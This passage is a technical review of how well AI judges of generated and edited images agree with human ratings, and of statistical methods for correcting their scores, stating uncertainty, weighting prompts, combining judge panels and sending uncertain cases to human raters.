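Chen and colleagues also trained six versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5, each on feedback from a different judge, and had people rank them. People ranked the version trained on HPSv2.1's feedback best for fit to the prompt, the Gemini Ultra version safest, and the GPT-4o version least biased. The version of the paper published in 2025 adds composition and visualization to the test and again finds GPT-4o best on average. Stronger models have since replaced all of these judges.

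Ye and colleagues trained ImgEdit-Judge from Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 200,000 ratings to grade edited images. They compared its scores with human scores on 60 images, counting a score as correct if it was within one point on a scale from 1 to 5. It was correct almost 70% of the time, more often than GPT-4o-mini or the original Qwen model.

Agreement within one point is a lenient test. If human scores from 1 to 5 are equally common, random scores pass 52% of the time and a judge that always answers 3 passes 60% of the time. With 60 images, a 70% pass rate has a 95% interval of about 57% to 80%, so the judge isn't clearly better than one that always answers 3. The exact-match rate and mean absolute error would be more informative.

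### The newest reward benchmarks

Multimodal RewardBench 2 is harder because it uses pairs from recent generators and leaves out the easiest cases. The table shows the best scores published for it in 2026, along with scores for some other recent judges. The first three rows come from *Auto-Rubric as Reward*, in which the judge writes and checks a list of yes-or-no criteria for each prompt before choosing an image. The other judges' scores come from Kan and colleagues.

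| Judge | Generated images | Edited images |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro with written criteria | 78.9% | 79.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 75.1% | 77.4% |
| GPT-5 with written criteria | 74.7% | 77.5% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 72.7% | 73.7% |
| RubricRM, 9 billion parameters | 72.0% | 75.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.8% | 71.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.5% | 68.5% |
| Agreement among people | 95.3% | 96.3% |

Small differences in this table mean little, because the margin of error with 1,000 pairs is nearly three points and the prompt also affects scores. Three papers report 57.6%, 59.4% and 61.2% for the same model, Qwen3-VL-8B, on generated images. GPT-5.4 also scored lower than the 70.5% that Hu and colleagues measured for the older GPT-5, possibly because of the prompt.

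A judge's overall score can also hide weak areas. Hu and colleagues found that judges did worst on prompts from WISE, one of the benchmark's five sources for generated images, where agreement with people ranged from 47% to 66%. Taking a majority vote over nine answers from the same judge raised accuracy by only about one point for GPT and Gemini models and didn't improve Qwen3-VL.

Ranking more than two images is much harder. On another benchmark, Kan and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 78.2% of the time with two edited images, 45.3% with three and 14.9% with four.

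A judge's score on the benchmark helps predict how useful it will be. Hu and colleagues had seven judges choose the best of eight outputs on four tasks. On every task, the judges' benchmark scores correlated above 0.8 with the quality of the outputs they chose. *Omni-Reward* (2025) covers more types of output, with 3,725 human-labelled pairs of text, images, video, audio and 3D objects. Its pairs come with written criteria, so it tests whether a judge can apply a stated preference rather than guess what people like in general.

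### What to report and when to test again

*Presence Is Not Faithfulness* (2026) studies images that take figures of speech in the prompt literally, and it reports its comparison with human ratings in more detail than most papers. Twelve people rated each of 30 images. The intraclass correlation was 0.784 for one rater and 0.978 for the average of all 12, and the judge's scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.939 with that average. These figures show that the human average is reliable, the test is small, and the images ranged from poor to good. The table lists what a full report would contain, with invented entries.

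| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Judge | exact model version, test date, one call per image, reasoning off |
| Prompt and scale | full text with rubric and examples; whole numbers from 1 to 5 |
| Images | 400 images, 100 from each of four generators, picked at random from last month's output |
| Raters | three per image, who did not know the generator or the judge's score |
| Human ceiling | one rater against the average of the other two: 0.62 |
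| Agreement | judge against the same averages: 0.58, with a 95% interval |
| Breakdown | correlation, mean absolute error and signed bias for each criterion and generator |
| Exclusions | unreadable answers, refusals and any images dropped because raters disagreed |

A judge that agrees well with human ratings now may not do so later. In Ku and colleagues' test, GPT-4o agreed with people almost as well as they agreed with one another. Hu and colleagues found GPT-4o so inaccurate on newer, harder pairs that they consider it no longer suitable for evaluating the best current models. The two tests also differ in format and in how the researchers chose the images, so age may not explain all of the decline.

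No study seems to have tracked one judge's agreement with people over time, so there is no evidence for retesting on a fixed schedule. A team should repeat the test when it changes the model, prompt, scale or examples, or when it adds a generator or a new kind of image. Between tests, it can rerun the judge each month on the same 100 rated images. If the scores shift by more than they do between two runs on the same day, the provider has probably changed the model. This check can't show whether the judge misses a new generator's flaws. Testing for that requires new images and new human ratings.

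## Correcting scores and stating their uncertainty

A team that has collected human ratings to test its judge can also use them to correct the judge's scores. The correction can adjust scores that are too high or too close together and show how uncertain an average is, but it can't identify flaws that the judge missed.

### Correcting single scores

In the five-image example near the start, people rated the images 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the judge gave them 3, 3.5, 4, 4.5 and 5. The line

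human = 2 × judge − 5

removes all the error. Subtracting the judge's average excess of one point would only reduce the mean absolute error from 1.0 to 0.6, because the scores would still be too close together.

Human and judge scores don't fall exactly on a line, so a team has to choose the correction's slope. Ordinary regression uses a slope of r × (human spread / judge spread), where r is the correlation and the spreads are standard deviations. Matching the spreads uses the same formula without r. Suppose human scores have a standard deviation of 1, the judge's have 0.5, and the correlation is 0.5. Regression gives a slope of 1 and a mean squared error of 0.75, but the corrected scores have only half the human spread. Matching gives a slope of 2 and restores the spread, but the mean squared error is 1.0, no better than giving every image the human average. Regression is therefore better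 for estimating single scores, but matching is better for reporting the share of images above a pass mark, because regression pulls scores towards the middle. *TECCI* (2026), a benchmark of difficult image edits that reports success rates, matches the mean and spread separately for each criterion.

A straight line is also the wrong shape if a judge is accurate on bad images but too generous with mediocre ones. Isotonic regression allows any shape, provided that a higher judge score never leads to a lower corrected score. It starts from the average human rating at each judge score and merges neighbors that are in the wrong order. Suppose equal numbers of images got each score:

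| Judge's score | Average human rating | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 2.6 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

The judge's 3s and 4s indicate the same quality, so they get the same corrected score. The correction makes the judge's average equal to the human average on the sample used to fit it. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) applied this method to three judges of medical answers, using 300 expert scores and fitting a separate curve for each judge and criterion. The raw scores were too low. The correction raised them all, which removed the average error but narrowed their range because the maximum stayed at 5.

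Isotonic regression needs enough ratings at every level. If only four images in the sample got a 1, the corrected value for every future 1 depends on those four, so fitting a straight line is safer when the sample is small. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) finds that isotonic regression overfits when a judge's output takes only a few distinct values, and recommends simpler curves.

The best comparison of correction methods is on text. Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026), in *Quantiles, Not Points*, tested more than a dozen methods with four AI judges and five sets of human ratings on a five-point scale. Quantile matching, which replaces each judge score with the human score of the same rank, performed best overall. For example, if the judge gives 3 or less to a fifth of the items and people give 2 or less to a fifth, a 3 becomes a 2. Quantile matching reduced the median error from about 0.77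 points to 0.53. The median Spearman correlation was 0.494 both before and after correction.

The first 100 or 200 human ratings gave most of the benefit, and using 200 worked about as well as using all of them. Correction also made cheap judges more competitive, with GPT-OSS-20b's error coming within 0.023 points of GPT-5's. But no method worked well on the one dataset that has a different rubric for every item. Image judges that write a new rubric for each prompt may be similarly hard to correct, because a score of 3 may not mean the same thing from one prompt to the next.

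### Corrections for each criterion or style

Subasic and colleagues recommend correcting the score for each quality separately. Image results from Mahdizadeh Sani and colleagues support this. Their judge was too harsh on fit to the prompt and too lenient on visual flaws, and a correction to the overall score would not have fixed either error.

The same reasoning applies to artistic styles, as with StyleJudge, and to types of chart. Suppose a judge gives two charcoal pictures 5 and 6 and a cubist picture 7, while people give them 8, 7 and 6. The judge is on average two points too low on charcoal and one too high on cubism. Correcting each style gives 7, 8 and 6. The cubist picture is now last, as in the human ratings, but the charcoal pictures are still in the wrong order because both gained two points. Any other correction that rises with the judge's score would also keep their order. Only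 new information about the two pictures can reverse it, such as a better prompt, a closer crop or a person's rating.

A score correction can sometimes include a measurable feature of the output. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) bases its correction for text answers on length as well as the judge's score, since judges often give long answers higher scores. A team grading images could do the same with brightness or printed text if a paired test has shown that these raise its judge's scores.

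Small groups make corrections unreliable. If the differences between judge and human scores have a standard deviation of 0.8 within a style, an offset measured on ten pictures has a standard error of 0.25. A common remedy is to start from the correction for all styles and apply only part of the extra offset for each one:

share to apply = n / (n + s²/t²)

where n is the number of rated pictures in the style, s is the standard deviation within a style, and t is the standard deviation of the true offsets between styles. With ten pictures, s = 0.8 and t = 0.3, the share is 0.58. With 50 pictures, it is 0.88.

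### Correcting an average

A benchmark mainly needs each generator's average score, which is easier to correct than individual scores. Suppose a judge gives 1,000 images an average of 3.9. On another 100 images that people have also rated, the judge averages 3.8 and people average 3.3. The judge's scores are 0.5 too high on average, so the corrected average for the 1,000 images is 3.9 − 0.5 = 3.4.

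Both parts of this calculation are uncertain. If the judge's scores have a standard deviation of 0.7 and the differences between judge and people have one of 0.8, the margin for a 95% interval is

1.96 × √(0.7²/1,000 + 0.8²/100) ≈ 0.16

so the interval runs from about 3.24 to 3.56. Using the judge's scores alone would give 3.86 to 3.94, which is much narrower but in the wrong place. In a test by Landesberg and Narayan on text, 95% intervals from raw judge scores missed the reference value in all 50 runs. GPT-5 supplied the reference values in that test, so it shows how badly such intervals can fail but not how far judges are from people.

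Almost all the uncertainty comes from the 100 human-rated images. Ten times as many judge scores would only reduce the margin from 0.163 to 0.157, while 100 more human ratings would reduce it to 0.12.

The method is called prediction-powered inference. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, showed that it gives valid intervals without any assumption about how the predicting model works. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies it to model judges that give pass/fail verdicts. It does make assumptions about the data:

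- The human-rated images are a random sample of the same kind of images as the rest. Picking the difficult ones would distort the correction.
- The judge's model, prompt and settings are the same for both sets.
- The team did not use the human-rated images to choose or train the judge. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) warns that reusing them makes the errors look too small and the intervals too narrow.
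- The human ratings measure what the team wants to know. If people overrate attractive faces, the corrected average will too.

The formula also treats images as independent. If several images come from each prompt, the team should sample whole prompts and calculate the interval from per-prompt averages.

### When the judge adds nothing

The alternative is to ignore the judge and average the 100 human ratings. If they have a standard deviation of 1, the margin is 0.20, so the judge's 1,100 scores reduced it by only 0.04, about as much as another 45 human ratings would have. If the human ratings have a standard deviation of 0.8, their margin is already 0.16, and the judge's scores don't reduce it. With a worse judge, the corrected average would be less precise than the human average alone.

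*PPI++* (2023) prevents this by giving the judge a weight, λ:

corrected average = human average + λ × (judge's average on the large set − judge's average on the rated set)

With λ = 1, this is the calculation above, 3.3 + (3.9 − 3.8) = 3.4, and with λ = 0 it is the human average. The best weight depends closely on the correlation r between judge and human scores, as *Bayesian Prediction-Powered Inference* (2024) explains, and it is zero when they are unrelated. At the best weight, 100 human ratings combined with unlimited judge scores give an estimate as precise as 100 / (1 − r²) human ratings would without a judge.

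| Correlation on single images | 100 human ratings plus the judge are worth |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 110 human ratings |
| 0.5 | 133 |
| 0.7 | 196 |
| 0.9 | 526 |

Many of the image judges described so far have correlations between 0.4 and 0.7 with human ratings, so using one would let a team collect between a sixth and a half fewer human ratings. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) cites a 2025 proof by Dorner and colleagues that no such correction can save more than half the human labels if the judge is no more capable than the model it grades.

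### Comparing two generators

It's tempting to measure a judge's error on one generator and apply the correction to all of them. This works only if the judge makes the same errors on each one. Suppose a judge passes 90% of good images and rejects 60% of bad ones. The usual correction for a pass rate is

true rate = (judge's pass rate + 0.6 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.6 − 1)

If the judge passes 70% of an old generator's images, the true rate is 60%. Suppose 60% of a new generator's images are also good, but the flaws in the rest are subtler and the judge rejects only half of those bad images. The judge then passes 74%, which the old correction turns into 68%. The generators are equally good, but the correction has increased the apparent gap between them from four points to eight. The correction's denominator, 0.5 here, is called Youden's J. The lower it is, the more the correction magnifies any gap caused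 by differences in the judge's errors.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found this problem in real data. When judges graded two models' answers to biology questions, J was far lower for one model than for the other (0.09 and 0.38 with Mistral Large as the judge). A shared correction ranked the worse model first with high confidence. Fiedler recommends measuring J for each model and distrusting the comparison if the values differ.

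Landesberg and Narayan suggest using only a small rated sample to check whether a correction fitted on one system can be reused on another. It can if the average error left after correction is close to zero. In their test, the correction worked on three text systems but failed on one designed to be unhelpful, where it overrated answers by 0.31. The same check is worth running on a generator with a new visual style.

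Correcting each generator's score separately makes comparisons less precise. If two generators' scores each have a margin of error of 0.16, the difference between them has a margin of about 0.23. Using the same prompts for both generators helps because it cancels out the difficulty of prompts that are hard for every generator. *PixelBench* (2026), a pixel-art benchmark with GPT-6 Astra as its judge, takes the difference between two configurations of a model on each task and reports the average with its 95% interval. That interval covers only the uncertainty from the choice of tasks, and any judge bias toward one model's style would still shift the result.

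### Intervals for single images

An average can be precise even when each score is not. Conformal prediction gives a range for a single score, using the judge's past errors. The simplest version has four steps:

1. The judge scores 99 images that people have already rated.
2. The team calculates the distance between the judge's score and the human score for each one.
3. It sorts the distances from smallest to largest and takes the 90th. Suppose it is 1.3.
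4. A new image's interval is its judge score plus or minus 1.3. A score of 3.6 becomes 2.3 to 4.9.

If the new image comes from the same population as the 99 rated images, its error is equally likely to land in any of the 100 places among their sorted distances, so it has a 90% chance of being no larger than the 90th. That 90% is an average over many possible samples of rated images. For a single sample of 99, the true coverage is typically within about three points of 90%.

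Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues tested a more flexible version in *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (April 2026). A small neural network used the judge's probabilities for the scores 1 to 5 to estimate how likely each human score was, so the intervals could be narrower for some items than for others. The test covered 5,717 items of 14 types. Most items were written answers to questions about images, not generated images, and only one person had rated each item.

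| Judge | Correlation with people | Mean absolute error | Average interval width | Average score for answers that people gave a 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Critic-7B | 0.40 | 1.031 | 3.05 | 2.7 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-vision-15B | 0.30 | 1.005 | 3.13 | 3.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.46 | 1.122 | 2.85 | 1.9 |

A scale from 1 to 5 has a range of 4, so these intervals cover about three quarters of it. Gemini assigned more than 99% of the probability to a single score in 83% of cases, yet its intervals were the narrowest. The tiny probabilities it assigned to the other scores evidently held useful information.

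Width depended heavily on the type of item. These are 5 of the 14:

| Type of item | LLaVA-Critic: width | Gemini: width | LLaVA-Critic: correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetics (AesBench) | 2.08 | 2.14 | 0.40 |
| Everyday photographs (COCO) | 2.43 | 2.40 | 0.36 |
| Charts (ChartQA) | 3.08 | 2.83 | 0.51 |
| AI-generated images (DiffusionDB) | 3.41 | 3.38 | 0.09 |
| Infographics (InfographicsVQA) | 3.50 | 2.93 | 0.41 |

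LLaVA-Critic's correlation was highest on charts, where its intervals were wide. Kumar and colleagues conclude that judges can rank answers without giving reliable scores. But a correlation of 0.51 means the ranking was not very good either, and on DiffusionDB the judge could neither rank answers nor score them reliably.

Part of the width comes from the human ratings, since each interval has to cover a single person's score. If single ratings vary around the common view with a standard deviation of 0.9, even a judge that matched the common view exactly would need an interval about 3 points wide. This variation also affects the last column of the judges' table. Some answers that got a 1 from one person deserved a 2 or 3, so even a perfect judge would seem to overrate them.

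On a set of image captions with several raters each, the average width of LLaVA-Critic's intervals fell to 0.68. Kumar and colleagues attribute this mainly to better ratings and a clearer task. The choice of judge also mattered, since Phi-4's intervals on a sample of the same captions were 3.60 wide.

The 90% guarantee applies to all items together, but LLaVA-Critic's intervals contained the human score for only 53% of the answers that people gave a 1, the ones a filter most needs to catch. Extending the intervals to end on whole scores raised that share to 89%, though the intervals then covered almost the entire scale. Using separate error limits for easy, medium and hard types of item, instead of a single limit, narrowed the whole-score intervals on easy types from 3.55 to 2.96 and slightly improved coverage on hard ones.

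### Weighting several prompts

For pairwise comparisons, uncertainty takes the form of a confidence, such as a 90% chance that people prefer the first image. A judge is well calibrated if it is right on about 90% of the pairs where it gives that figure. Slyman, Tanjim and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating MLLM-as-a-judge via Multimodal Bayesian Prompt Ensembles*, improved GPT-4o's calibration by combining its answers to differently worded prompts. Their method first sorts unlabeled generated images into groups that look alike. It then uses a few human-labeled pairs to learn how much weight each prompt should have in each group. Prompts gain weight when they give high probability to the human choice, and a penalty keeps the weights from collapsing onto one prompt too easily. For a new pair,

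probability = Σ over groups (closeness to the group × Σ over prompts (prompt's weight in the group × prompt's probability))

where the closeness values add up to 1, as do the weights in each group. An image halfway between two groups therefore uses a blend of their weights.

The table shows results on HPSv2, a set of human preferences between generated images, with ten prompts and 20 labeled pairs. Calibration error is the average gap between the judge's confidence and how often it was right.

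| Method | Calibration error | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One prompt, picked at random | 0.260 | 66.7% |
| The prompt that did best on the 20 pairs | 0.127 | 81.2% |
| Plain average of ten prompts | 0.142 | 80.4% |
| Weighted average, same weights for all images | 0.114 | 81.0% |
| Weighted average, weights by image group | 0.091 | 82.0% |

Plain averaging, which needs no labels, produced most of the improvement over a random prompt. Weighting by group reduced the calibration error by another third but added only 1.6 points of accuracy. Using 64 groups instead of 4 made almost no difference, so matching prompts closely to kinds of image probably isn't the main source of the gain. With many groups and 200 labels, however, a prompt that called the judge a landscape artist got the most weight on pictures of fields and skies, a small sign that the role a prompt gives the judge can matter.

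The method has to run the judge ten times per pair. On pairs where neither image should have won, the ideal confidence would be 50%. Plain averaging also came closest to this, with an average of 66%, compared with 71% for the weighted method and 84% for a random prompt. The judge was GPT-4o, an old model, so the gains may differ with a newer one.

### Panels of judges

Different models might seem to offer more independent opinions than different prompts do. The benefit depends on how often they make the same mistakes. If k judges have an average error correlation of ρ, they are worth

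k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

independent judges. Kohli tested nine models from seven families on three sets of language-reasoning questions, each answered by 100 people. On the first set, the error correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth 2.2. No number of similar judges could be worth more than 1/0.39, or about 2.6. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time and the best single judge 71.8%. On the other two sets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points.

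Newer models share even more of their errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose between text answers. On one set, their average accuracy was 92% and their error correlation was 0.56, so the three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Adding other models, including five weaker open ones, raised that number to 3.8 but lowered the panel's majority-vote accuracy from 93.3% to 91.5%.

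Counting every vote as separate evidence can also create false findings. Hossain and colleagues used ten open judges and found that up to 28% of comparisons seemed statistically significant only because the test treated ten votes on one item as ten observations. A panel's votes on an image should together count as one observation.

There is less evidence on images. In *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images* (2026), agreement between judges (kappa) ranged from 0.37 to 0.69. Gemini accepted 99.4% of real images but only 43.8% of altered ones, the lowest rate of any judge, so which judges are on a panel could change how many images pass. Kumar and colleagues found that combining all three judges' probabilities gave wider intervals (3.14) than using Gemini alone (2.85).

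Averaging scores has the same limit as voting. If three judges' errors each have a standard deviation of 0.8 and a correlation of 0.56, the error of their average has a standard deviation of 0.67, compared with 0.46 if the errors were independent. Even 100 such judges would only reduce it to 0.60, because averaging doesn't remove errors the judges share, such as overlooking the same flaw. Correcting each judge against human ratings before averaging at least keeps the strictest one from lowering the average. The judges will then agree more closely, as they did in the medical study, but partly because the team has fitted them all to the same human scores.

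### Sending uncertain cases to people

Human ratings help most on images the judge is likely to get wrong. Suppose a well-calibrated judge compares 1,000 pairs, with 95% confidence on 600 and 65% on the other 400. It will get about 30 of the first group wrong and 140 of the second. If people decide the 400 uncertain pairs, only the 30 errors remain among the judge's verdicts. If the judge is overconfident and gets only 80% of the first group right, 120 errors remain, and its confidence scores don't reveal the extra errors.

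Slyman and colleagues measured this trade-off by accepting only verdicts above a given confidence and counting the errors among them. Their group-weighted prompts had the lowest error whatever share of the pairs the judge decided. For images with scores, a conformal interval can be used to decide which ones a person should check. If the pass mark is 3, an image with an interval of 3.4 to 4.8 passes automatically, while one with an interval of 2.3 to 4.9 goes to a person. With intervals as wide as those in Kumar and colleagues' main test, people would have to check most of the images.

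Disagreement between judges is a less reliable signal because it misses the errors they share. Kohli's nine judges gave the same answer on 319 of 1,000 items in the first set, and about 9% of those answers were wrong. People should therefore also check a random sample of the confident cases.

The team didn't pick the uncertain images at random, so it can't use them as the sample for correcting an average. It can use the human ratings directly for those images and use the random sample to correct the judge's average on the rest. If people give 400 uncertain images an average of 2.8 and the corrected average for the other 600 is 3.8, the overall average is 0.4 × 2.8 + 0.6 × 3.8 = 3.4.
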